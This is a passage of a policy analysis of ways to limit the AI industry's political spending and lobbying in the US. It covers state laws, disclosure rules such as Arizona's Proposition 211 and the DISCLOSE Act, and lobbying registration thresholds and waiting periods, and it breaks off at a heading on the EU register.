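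Hawaii was the first to enact a similar law. Its governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling* (Kelleher, 2026). A draft of the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) describes the creation of a corporation as "a privilege granted by the State, not a natural right". Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, warned legislators that the bill was probably unconstitutional.

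A scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* thought that even this Supreme Court might hesitate to say that "the First Amendment constitutionalizes corporate law". That would be a large step, because corporate law has always been mainly state law. But the justices could reject the states' theory without rewriting corporate law, by holding that a state may not use it to punish speech. Citizens United already rejected the idea that a corporation gives up its speech rights in return for the advantages of a charter, so the states' theory will probably lose unless the Court reconsiders that part of the ruling. Congress has also largely reserved the financing of federal elections for federal law, so even a valid state law might not apply to the congressional races where the AI networks spent most of their money.

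If these laws survive, they would affect the AI industry's committees unevenly. Meta could no longer fund its committees in a state with such a law. Public First Action, a non-profit that passes other people's money to super PACs, would face the same ban. An AI executive could still pay for advertisements with their own money. A super PAC funded only by individuals might also be covered, since Montana's list includes unincorporated associations. Its donors could then spend separately.

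### Firms with foreign owners

Foreign citizens may not spend money on US elections, and the courts have upheld that ban. In 2023, Maine's voters approved a similar ban on political spending by companies in which a foreign government owns at least 5 percent. The theory is that a foreign government shouldn't be able to spend through a company when it can't spend directly.

The difficulty is that the other 95 percent may belong to Americans. A federal court blocked the law before it took effect, and the Maine Ethics Commission records that the appeals court in Boston upheld that order in July 2025. *Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine’s Decision* (Erikson, 2026) reports that the lower court permanently blocked important parts of the law, but not all of it, around the end of September 2026. Erikson's organisation, Free Speech For People, campaigns for such bans.

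A ban with a higher threshold, or one limited to companies that a foreign government controls, would be easier to defend but would cover fewer AI developers. Several have raised money from Gulf states' investment funds, though a small stake wouldn't trigger such a law. American executives and investors could still give their own money.

### A constitutional amendment

A constitutional amendment could overcome all these rulings. Some proposals would reserve constitutional rights for human beings, which would allow limits on companies but leave Andreessen and Brockman free to spend. Others would let Congress and the states set reasonable limits on all election spending, including spending by individuals.

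Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress must normally approve an amendment, followed by three-quarters of the states (38). In 2014, the Senate voted 54 to 42 in favour of a proposal of the second kind, short of the 60 votes needed even to end debate. All the votes in favour came from Democrats and their allies. No amendment is likely to pass without substantial Republican support, although the results in Montana and Maine suggest that many Republican voters would accept one.

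| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach executives and investors who give in their own names? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter coordination rules | Proposed | Only if they or the groups they fund work with a candidate |
| Cap on gifts to super PACs (Maine) | Blocked; appeal apparently undecided | Yes, but they could buy advertisements themselves |
| No corporate power to spend (Montana) | Passed in November; lawsuit pending | No, except perhaps when they give through a group |
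| No corporate power to spend (Hawaii) | Signed; takes effect in July 2027 | No, except perhaps when they give through a group |
| Ban on firms with foreign government owners (Maine) | Important parts permanently blocked | No |
| Constitutional amendment | No proposal has passed Congress | Only if it allows limits on individuals |

### The free speech objections

Opponents argue that because reaching voters costs money, limiting what a group can raise also limits how many people hear it, even if the group may say whatever it likes. In a brief summarised on its *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* page, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the First Amendment forbids Maine's cap because these super PACs only spend independently. Under the cap, one billionaire acting alone may spend $10 million on advertisements, but 100 people who want to answer him can't put $100,000 each into a common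 fund, so a limit meant to reduce the power of wealth would favour the very richest.

One objection to the corporate laws is that they also silence civil rights groups, gun owners' associations, environmental charities and small businesses, which are often corporations, as Citizens United was. People join such groups because they can't afford to reach many voters alone. National Law Review, criticising Hawaii's law, says the law's supporters wrongly separate a corporation's powers from the rights of the people who make it up. It also objects that the state is using corporate law expressly to suppress political speech. If a state could do that, it could presumably also refuse a charter to any group that criticised the governor.

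Newspapers and broadcasters are corporations too. Montana exempts news companies so that they aren't shut down, but the state must then decide which companies count as the press. It would be hard to classify a technology company that publishes a newsletter or owns a social network. The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on freedom of the press and of assembly as well as freedom of speech.

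Legislators who set spending limits also have a conflict of interest, because the limits affect their own re-election. Incumbents are well known and can attract attention without paying for it, while a challenger may need a few rich supporters to become known. This concern applies less to Maine's cap and Montana's law, which voters passed, but it applies strongly to an amendment that would let Congress choose the limits.

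Finally, opponents of limits say that advertisements only try to persuade voters, who remain free to ignore them. The AI groups' losses in November, including Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina, support this. Supporters of limits can reply that voters have no chance to reject the threat of spending when it makes a legislator quietly drop a bill.

The objection that a cap keeps people from pooling their money is strong against a limit of $5,000 but much weaker against one of $1 million, which would still have stopped more than nine-tenths of the lead committee's money. The corporate laws leave each person free to speak, but they burden thousands of organisations unrelated to AI and don't reach the people who paid for Leading the Future. A high cap on gifts to super PACs would fit the AI industry's spending better than anything Montana or Hawaii has passed, but under SpeechNow a $1 million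 cap is unconstitutional, just as a $5,000 cap is.

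## Disclosure of political money

Courts that strike down limits on political spending usually still let governments require donors and spenders to disclose what they gave and spent. Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from giving or spending, so it can reduce regulatory capture only indirectly, by deterring donors, changing how people vote or making lawmakers more careful about whom they help.

Any disclosure rule has to specify which donors and payees a group must report, when the information is released, and who can see it. A weakness in one of these can undermine the rest. For example, a complete list of donors can't help voters decide how to vote in an election if it appears a year later.

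| Question | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) group |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave? | Names everyone who gave more than $200 in a year | Generally names nobody |
| Whom did it pay? | Names everyone it paid more than $200 in a year, but not always their subcontractors | Names its largest contractors and the groups it funded |
| When? | Monthly or quarterly in election years, and within a day or two for large advertising purchases | Once a year, often in the following autumn, though advertisements urging a vote have the same quick deadlines |
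| Who sees it? | The public, through the FEC | The public, through a tax return without donors' names |

### Where the trail of donors stops

Public records show that Public First Action, a non-profit, gave $24.3 million to its network's super PACs, but not who gave the non-profit that money. Since 2020, non-profits of this kind haven't had to give their donors' names to the tax authorities either. Public First Action's tax return for 2026 may not become public until November 2027.

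Money can also pass through several committees. Koltai found that Public First PAC had paid out $4.4 million, including $4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. Someone who looks up the donors to Jobs and Democracy PAC finds another PAC and a non-profit with similar names. The PAC's filings identify individual donors such as Dario Amodei, but the non-profit's filings don't identify its donors.

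Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit, can also keep its donors private. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes more than 80 X users who were probably paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts weren't labelled as advertisements. One labelled post mentioned Build American AI, but that isn't enough to show that the group paid for the rest.

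Voters who see an advertisement usually learn only the name of the committee behind it. Techdirt's *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) argues that PACs get influence from their names as well as their money. Voters could not tell from the names American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC that either group is connected to AI.

Even donors who are eventually named can stay hidden for months. Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000 on 21 October 2025, and the committee reported the gift 101 days later, on 30 January 2026. That delay did little harm because the primaries were still to come. But Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes a group, Lead Left PAC, that spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries and timed its activity so that it didn't have to name its donors until the voting was over. An AI committee could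 legally do the same.

### Leading the Future's two Delaware companies

On 10 June 2026, Think Big (2026) reported spending $357,785.23 on digital and television advertising for Joseph Morelle, a New York congressman. The form lists the amounts, the dates, the candidate and only one payee, Lantern Production Consultants LLC.

Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint about Lantern with the FEC in May. Lantern registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, the same day as Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, which American Mission uses. Both companies use the addresses of mailbox services in Nevada, and neither has a website or, as far as the centre could find, any client outside Leading the Future's network. By the end of April 2026, Think Big had paid Lantern about $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge about $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent. The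 payments covered polling, research, consulting, post, text messages and television, which campaigns normally buy from several specialist firms.

The sums grew during the year. By late October, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. The total was $38.7 million.

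Using a main contractor isn't illegal in itself. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that a committee need not name its contractor's subcontractors, because the contractor was a separate business, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge don't meet these conditions and only pass money on, so the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work.

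The FEC has sometimes enforced this. In a 2002 settlement, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted he had paid a phone-bank firm through his advertising agency because he didn't want its name in his reports. The firm had links to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 committees, which had allegedly sent more than $750 million through two firms. They thought a committee had to name subcontractors only if the main contractor was "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center was still challenging that dismissal in court when it filed the AI complaint.

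There is strong evidence that the two companies exist to serve the network, but less is known about what happened inside them, because no outsider has seen their contracts or knows who runs them. If Lantern has staff who plan and buy the advertising, Think Big's defence would be stronger than it looks. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, but had earlier told Wired that its methods were legal.

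Campaign Legal Center suggests that the real contractors may not want people to know that they work for an unpopular industry. They may also want to hide their work for Leading the Future because it supports both parties, while political consultants tend to serve only one. More seriously, hiding the contractors could conceal coordination between a candidate and a super PAC, because the rule on advertising firms that work for both is hard to enforce if nobody knows which firm the super PAC uses. Still, the companies hide only where the money went. Leading the Future's main donors remain public, so the secrecy of the non-profits matters more for judging who is trying to influence AI law.

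The complaint was still pending in early December 2026. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the FEC had been without the four members it needs to act on complaints for 19 months. More than 300 cases had accumulated, and about a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The Senate expected to vote on 7 December on two Republican nominees, who would join the two remaining Democrats. An investigation needs four votes, so any one of the four members could then block it.

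### Why courts accept disclosure

In Buckley v. Valeo, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure for three reasons: it tells voters whom a candidate may favour, it deters corruption, and it helps investigators detect illegal contributions. The Court required a "substantial relation" between the information and one of these aims, a test that is easier to meet than the one it applies to spending limits. It also made an exception for groups whose donors would probably face threats or reprisals.

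In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), eight of the nine justices agreed that the government could require the group Citizens United to identify itself in its advertisements and report its spending. The majority expected prompt disclosure on the internet to let voters and shareholders hold companies to account, which was part of its answer to fears of unlimited corporate spending. But federal law mostly doesn't require that disclosure for money that goes through a 501(c)(4) group.

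The Supreme Court limited disclosure rules in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California had required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their main donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the donor lists online. By six votes to three, the Court struck down the requirement because the state collected names from every charity and hardly ever used them to investigate fraud. A disclosure rule now has to be "narrowly tailored", which means that a government can't collect far more names than it needs for its purpose.

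Election disclosure laws are easier to defend, since informing voters is itself a good reason for publishing donors' names. But under *Bonta*, a law is more vulnerable to legal challenge if it names very small donors or people who never meant to pay for election advertising. Laws that trace money through several groups can easily name people who never meant to fund such advertising.

### Arizona's search for the original source

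In 2022, 72 percent of Arizona's voters approved Proposition 211, which gives the public a right to know "the original source of all major contributions" behind election advertising. According to KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court upholds voter-approved dark money law* (2026), the law applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on statewide races, or more than a lower threshold on other elections, and requires them to name anyone who gave at least $5,000.

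Suppose an investor gives $1 million to a non-profit, which gives it to a second non-profit, which gives it to a super PAC that advertises for a candidate for governor. Under ordinary rules, the super PAC names the second non-profit, but Arizona's law requires it to name the investor. The groups in between must keep records and pass them on, and the advertisement must name the three largest original donors. Donors get 21 days' notice before a group spends their money on election advertising. If they refuse, their names stay private and the group can't use their money that way.

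Arizona's law would mainly reveal donors to AI committees in state races, but a similar federal law would have revealed the people behind Public First Action's $24.3 million.

Opponents have challenged the law in state and federal courts. In June 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) dismissed most of the claims that two non-profits and two anonymous donors had brought under the state constitution. Campaign Legal Center's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) explains that the court refused to strike down the law as a whole but let the plaintiffs try to show that it violates their own freedom of speech. Campaign Legal Center said the decision upheld strong disclosure. The law firm Holtzman Vogel welcomed the decision in *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* because the court had recognised separate protection for speech under the state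 constitution. Both accounts are accurate, and the law remains in force.

Arizona's legislative leaders argue in another case that the law violates the separation of powers. The state supreme court ruled 5–2 that they could sue (Center for Arizona Policy, *Victory as Arizona Supreme Court Allows Prop 211 Challenge to Proceed*), and the case was back before a trial judge in early 2026. A federal judge dismissed a challenge by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, and its foundation. Both groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

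Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation v. Meyer* objects that the law may name people who knew nothing about the advertisements they supposedly supported. The right to refuse addresses much of this objection, though a donor who overlooks the notice could still be named unexpectedly. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most campaign finance regulation, adds that the law covers more people, more kinds of speech and a longer period than earlier disclosure laws. That is true, and it could matter after *Bonta*. But a narrower law that traced money only as far as the first non-profit would be easy to avoid.

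### The DISCLOSE Act

The DISCLOSE Act would bring a similar approach to federal elections. Recent versions would require any company, union or non-profit that spent more than $10,000 on election advertising to report it within 24 hours and name donors who gave $10,000 or more. Transfers to other groups would count, so a non-profit couldn't avoid the rule by paying a super PAC.

A donor could still avoid disclosure by forbidding the group to spend the gift on elections, if the group kept the money in a separate account. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action might qualify for this exemption, even though they can free the group's other money for campaigning.

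The House passed the bill 219 to 206 in 2010, and later that year its Senate supporters fell one vote short of the 60 needed to end debate. A 2022 attempt failed with the Senate split 49 to 49. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but to pass it they would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

### What shareholders can learn

Companies can also disclose their political spending to shareholders. In 2011, ten law professors asked the SEC to require public companies to do this. More than a million people wrote to the SEC about the idea, most of them in favour. At the end of 2015, Congress barred the SEC from spending money to complete such a rule, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. The ban covers rules about political contributions, gifts to tax-exempt groups and trade association dues, which are the payments outsiders find hardest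 to trace.

Many large companies voluntarily publish some of their political spending, often after shareholders ask. The CPA-Zicklin Index, which the Center for Political Accountability produces with a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, scores S&P 500 companies on what they publish about this spending. A company can spend heavily and still score well if it has good policies and reports. Shareholder pressure also works poorly where one person controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

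Joining the stock market therefore reveals less about an AI developer's politics than one might expect. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, its main business risks, important lawsuits and its top executives' pay. It has no general duty to list political gifts. It must reveal them if they are "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important, but large companies' gifts seldom are. Campaign Legal Center noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth close to $1 trillion and preparing to list. For a company of that size, Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action come to:

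$40 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.004 percent of its value.

A gift could still be material for other reasons, for example if it broke the law or threatened an important government contract. A company that chooses to describe its political spending must not mislead investors about it. But none of these duties covers what executives and investors do with their own money. If OpenAI had been publicly traded in 2025, its shareholders would have learned nothing more about the $12.5 million Greg Brockman gave.

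### What disclosure changes

Disclosure seems to deter few ordinary donors. Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer's *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (2016) used records of individual contributions in state elections between 2000 and 2008. When contributions became more visible to the public, candidates lost less than one donor each on average. Small donors and people with unusual political views were no more likely than others to stop giving.

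In a survey experiment, *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2014), Raymond La Raja found more reluctance. Some people said they would give less, or nothing, if their names became public, especially if those around them had different political views. Both results may be right, since Wood and Spencer studied existing donors and La Raja also asked people who might give. What people do is usually better evidence than what they say they would do. Neither study covers donors who choose a non-profit because it is private. Some of Public First Action's donors might have given less, or nothing, if they had expected publicity.

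Knowing who paid can give voters a useful shortcut. Arthur Lupia (1994) questioned 339 voters in Los Angeles County about five rival ballot measures on insurance. Those who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters. This is encouraging for disclosure, because AI law is at least as complicated as insurance. In an experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013), people who saw an outside group's attack on a candidate supported the candidate more if they also saw who funded the group.

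These benefits depend on voters getting the information. David Primo (2013) found that news about who funded a ballot campaign added almost nothing to what voters learned from other coverage. Naming donors in the advertisement, as Arizona requires, should work better than listing them in a database.

Disclosing donors' names may matter more for AI money than for most political money. Bot Mutiny cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. A super PAC that wants stricter AI rules commissioned the poll, and people often vote for their party's candidate whatever they tell pollsters. But if even one voter in fifty changed sides, that could decide a close race and would help explain why the networks' advertisements don't mention AI.

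Fewer studies examine how lawmakers respond to disclosure. In the 1970s, the FEC audited the campaigns in about a tenth of House districts, chosen at random, and published the results. Wood and Grose (2022) found that the audited members were more likely to retire and tended to lose votes. Because the districts were chosen at random, this is good evidence that publicity can hurt politicians. However, the audits exposed rule violations, whereas most political money from the AI industry is legal.

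Who sees the information also seems to matter. Simeon Djankov and colleagues (2010) compared what members of parliament in 175 countries had to disclose about their finances. Countries that made the disclosures public had less corruption, but countries where members disclosed only to parliament did not. This doesn't prove that disclosure reduced corruption, because less corrupt countries may be more willing to publish.

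No study shows that disclosure has prevented regulatory capture. After municipal bond underwriters were required to name the consultants they paid, they kept paying them until regulators banned the payments. Disclosure can even help a donor who wants to frighten legislators. Leading the Future's threat to the industry's opponents works only if those opponents know who is behind the group and how much money it has.

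### Privacy and retaliation

The main objection to disclosure is that it can expose people to punishment for their views. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, whose members there risked losing their jobs or being attacked. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the state have it. Punishment can also come from the public. Brendan Eich resigned as head of Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, in 2014 after an outcry over $1,000 he had given six years earlier to a campaign against same-sex marriage.

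The plaintiffs in Arizona made the same argument to the state's supreme court. Their lawyers pointed to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 as an example of a "retaliatory environment", the Arizona Capitol Times reported. Kirk was a public figure, so his death is weak evidence of the risks to a donor whose name appears in a state database. But a donor could reasonably fear even a small risk, and a person who stays silent out of fear loses as much whether or not the threat is real.

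Supporters of disclosure reply that the law can protect people in danger without hiding everyone else. Courts have exempted threatened groups since *Buckley*, and Arizona's law exempts donors who show a serious risk of physical harm. Justice Antonin Scalia went further in 2010, writing that making people stand up in public for their political acts "fosters civic courage". But such courage is hard to ask of someone who may lose a job, and donors often can't prove a threat before someone makes one.

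A high disclosure threshold would deal with more of the problem than case-by-case exceptions. An OpenAI engineer who gives $500 to a group that her company's president is spending against has good reason to want privacy, and her gift won't influence anyone in Congress. A donor who gives $5 million may well influence Congress, and usually has more protection against losing a job. Yet federal rules require disclosure of the engineer's name and employer if she gives the $500 to a candidate, while they let the $5 million donor stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4) group.

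## Limits on lobbying

Federal law regulates lobbying mainly by requiring disclosure and lets companies spend as much on it as they like. Unlike a political contribution, lobbying gives the official no money. Lobbyists explain what a bill would do, draft amendments and argue for them, and this work can be useful even to an official who disagrees with them.

The First Amendment also protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", and companies sometimes have good reason to use it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline and set off urgent negotiations, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A strict limit on lobbying could have made it harder for the company to contest a decision aimed at it alone.

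### What AI developers spend on lobbying

The table gives federal lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026, from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
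| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 lobbyists. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

Spending by the newer companies rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). This growth implies a second-quarter total of $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently, so the trend is more reliable than either total. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*,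 2026).

Many organisations besides AI developers lobby on AI, including copyright owners whose interests often conflict with those of the developers. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

The newer developers' spending on lobbying is much smaller than the election spending linked to them. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. At that rate, Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action would be more than five times its lobbying for the year, and the Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future would be more than five times OpenAI's. A cap on lobbying would therefore not apply to most of this political money.

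Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but not what they asked for. Anthropic's filings list subjects including export controls, AI safety standards and Defense Department purchasing, but they don't show whether its lobbyists wanted stricter or looser safety standards. The public therefore can't use the filings to check whether the company's private requests match its public support for regulation.

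### Why a cap on lobbying budgets would probably fail

The main Supreme Court decision on lobbying is United States v. Harriss (1954). A 1946 law required people who raised or received money to influence Congress to register and to report the money. The government charged several people and a farm group with failing to report money they had used to influence laws on farm prices. Some of it paid for conversations with members of Congress, and some paid for a campaign to get other people to write to Congress.

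The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the registration and reporting rules. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that legislators can't properly judge the pressures they face without knowing who is behind them. Congress wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". To keep the law from being too vague, the Court limited it to people and groups whose main purposes included influencing legislation by communicating directly with Congress. Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought the majority had rewritten the law to save it, and that people who had only exercised their rights might still break it by accident.

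United States v. Harriss is a good precedent for requiring disclosure but a poor one for a cap. Chief Justice Warren stressed that Congress had not tried to prohibit lobbying, and a cap would prohibit any lobbying above a certain amount. The Court's reasoning against campaign spending limits in Buckley v. Valeo would also apply to a lobbying cap. The government would have to show that lobbying budgets lead to the exchange of official acts for money, which would be very hard because the money goes to lobbyists rather than to officials.

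Congress has more freedom over taxes. In 1959 the Supreme Court unanimously held that companies had no right to deduct lobbying costs from their taxable income, and federal law now rules out most such deductions. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed going further, with a tax of 35 percent on a company's annual lobbying spending between $500,000 and $1 million, 60 percent on the next $4 million and 75 percent on anything above $5 million. A developer that spent $7 million a year would owe:

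(35% × $0.5 million) + (60% × $4 million) + (75% × $2 million) = $4.1 million.

That is a small sum for companies as valuable as Anthropic and OpenAI, though it might deter a trade association of small developers. A special tax on lobbying might also be unconstitutional. Refusing a tax deduction only withholds a subsidy, but a special tax looks more like a penalty for speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

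### Gifts, success fees and fundraising

Courts are more willing to accept limits on what lobbyists give to officials. Congress's ethics rules bar members and their staff from taking most gifts from lobbyists and from companies that employ them, and since 2007 the law has also barred lobbyists from knowingly giving such gifts. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld a Kentucky law that banned lobbyists' gifts to state legislators. A gift is a direct benefit to an official, so it fits the Supreme Court's narrow definition of corruption. But these bans probably do little to limit AI companies, whose influence seldom depends on gifts.

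Most states also ban success fees, which a client pays a lobbyist only if a bill passes or fails as the client wanted. States fear that a lobbyist who will earn nothing from a defeat may be tempted to bribe or mislead legislators. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld Florida's ban, relying on very old Supreme Court decisions. Opponents say that success fees help clients who can't afford to pay a lobbyist every month, but Meta and Google can afford to. In-house lobbyists at AI companies may have a similar incentive if they own company shares, because a favourable law could raise the share price. A ban on success fees would probably not cover those shares.

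Lobbyists can also help candidates by collecting contributions from other people. Campaigns must disclose large sums that registered lobbyists raise for them. Lobbyists must also report their own campaign contributions twice a year, along with gifts to presidential libraries and payments for events that honour officials. Banning lobbyists from raising money would be riskier in court, because the Second Circuit struck down Connecticut's bans on lobbyists' contributions and fundraising in Garfield.

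All these fundraising rules depend on lobbyist registration. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly hosted a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner in March 2025 (Massoglia, *Money in Politics Roundup*, 2025). Few chief executives are registered lobbyists, and a campaign doesn't have to disclose how much an unregistered host raised.

### Waiting periods for former officials

Companies can hire former officials for their contacts as well as their knowledge. Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one. Senior congressional staff must wait a year before lobbying the people they used to work with, and senior executive branch officials face similar limits on contacting their former agencies. These rules restrict contact with officials, so a former senator can plan an AI company's lobbying campaign from her first day out of office, as long as someone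 else contacts Congress.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimates what a lobbyist's connection to a member of Congress is worth. It measures how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a member changed when that member left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy as before, but had lost a contact in Congress. Those who had worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue after the senator left, a loss of roughly $180,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been powerful. For lobbyists who had worked for House members, the drop was about 10 percent and less certain.

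Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found further evidence that contacts matter. When a legislator moved to a committee that covered different subjects, lobbyists connected to that legislator tended to start working on those subjects too. A lobbyist hired mainly for expertise in health care would have little reason to follow a senator into defence policy.

Clients evidently pay for access, though neither study shows that the access changed any laws. The former Senate aides kept about three-quarters of their revenue after their old boss left office, so their knowledge and other contacts must have been valuable too. A waiting period probably does more to delay the use of a contact than to prevent it, because a senator may stay in office for decades after an aide leaves. The time-out under Rule G-37 seems to have had the same weakness.

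In 2018, Missouri voters approved a stricter rule that banned state legislators and their staff from paid lobbying for two years after they left the legislature. In *Miller v. Ziegler* (2024), the Eighth Circuit held that the ban violated the free speech rights of the two people and one company that had challenged it. Presidio Environmental wanted to hire Rockne Miller, a former legislator, to argue for a minor change to a permit law. John LaVanchy looked after committee records for the legislature and wanted a better-paid job.

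The judges applied strict scrutiny because the ban stopped the two men from lobbying at all, whatever they were willing to disclose. Missouri said it was preventing corruption, but admitted that it had no evidence of any. Its expert's examples mostly showed that former officials had good access. In one example, a speaker of Missouri's House had taken bribes from a lobbyist some thirty years earlier. But the speaker was still in office and the lobbyist had never worked for the legislature, so a waiting period would not have prevented the bribery.

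The court also thought the ban was both too narrow and too broad, because it allowed occasional lobbying but barred a records clerk from lobbying local governments, where he had no special influence. Shorter bans were enough in North Carolina (six months) and New Mexico (one year).

The judges addressed the best argument for waiting periods only in a footnote. A company can reward a legislator's vote with a well-paid job later, and the two may never say anything a prosecutor could use. The judges replied that Missouri's bribery laws already forbid such deals and that the state hadn't explained why those laws weren't enough. Missouri could have cited Buckley, which rejected the argument that bribery laws made contribution limits unnecessary.

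The ruling protects only the three challengers, and Missouri may still enforce the ban against other people (Holtzman Vogel, *In Compliance*, 2024). A legislature that wanted a rule less likely to be struck down could collect evidence of jobs traded for votes and limit the ban to one year and to lobbying former colleagues. The federal rule for congressional staff is already close to this.

### Who has to register

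Federal law counts someone as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period, according to the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Research and preparation for the contacts count towards the 20 percent.

An organisation with its own lobbyists also doesn't have to register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less. But these sums are so low that the two personal tests usually determine whether registration is required, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA’s Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

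Suppose an AI developer hires a former senator as a full-time policy adviser after her waiting period ends. She works 520 hours in three months. During that time she speaks to ten senators about a bill to override state AI laws, and the conversations and preparation take 95 hours:

95 ÷ 520 = 18.3 percent.

The adviser isn't a lobbyist under the law because she spent 95 hours lobbying, less than the 104 that would make her one. If the developer had hired her for only 300 hours, those 95 hours would be 32 percent of her time and she would count as a lobbyist. A company can therefore keep an adviser off the register by giving her more work other than lobbying.

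A large developer already files lobbying reports because it has other lobbyists. If it also employs a former senator who doesn't have to register, its reported total should include the cost of her lobbying, but it wouldn't have to name her, so the public wouldn't learn that she was lobbying for it. An employer may also remove a lobbyist from the register if lobbying has fallen below 20 percent of that person's working time and is likely to stay there for the next quarter (Crowell & Moring's *Revisions to Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*).

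Several other kinds of influence don't count as lobbying contacts:

- Talking to most career officials, including many who might write technical standards for AI. The law covers the president, White House staff, political appointees and senior military officers.
- Technical discussions that a government contract requires. A developer's engineers can brief the Defense Department in this way, but asking for a new contract or a change in policy would count.
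- Taking part in a federal advisory committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen all have seats on White House advisory bodies, according to Issue One, so some of their advice to the government may be exempt.
- Advertisements that ask the public to contact Congress. The non-profits in both AI networks run campaigns of this kind.

Nobody knows how many people lobby without registering, but the political scientist Timothy LaPira estimated in 2013 that there was about one for every registered lobbyist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits lobbyists' reports for Congress, but it audits only registered lobbyists, so it can't find people who never registered. GAO finds that registered lobbyists mostly comply. Its *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) estimated that 97 percent of new registrants had filed the reports they owed. The congressional offices that run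 the register can't enforce the law, which is the job of the US attorney in Washington.

Congress could fix much of this by dropping the 20 percent test and requiring registration from anyone a company pays to contact officials more than a few times a year. Harriss suggests that courts would accept the change, since it would require only disclosure. But engineers who visit Congress several times to explain a safety test might also have to register, and some would stay away. Exempting people who only answer officials' technical questions would help, although a skilled lobbyist can easily argue for a policy while answering a question.

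### The EU register and the AI Act

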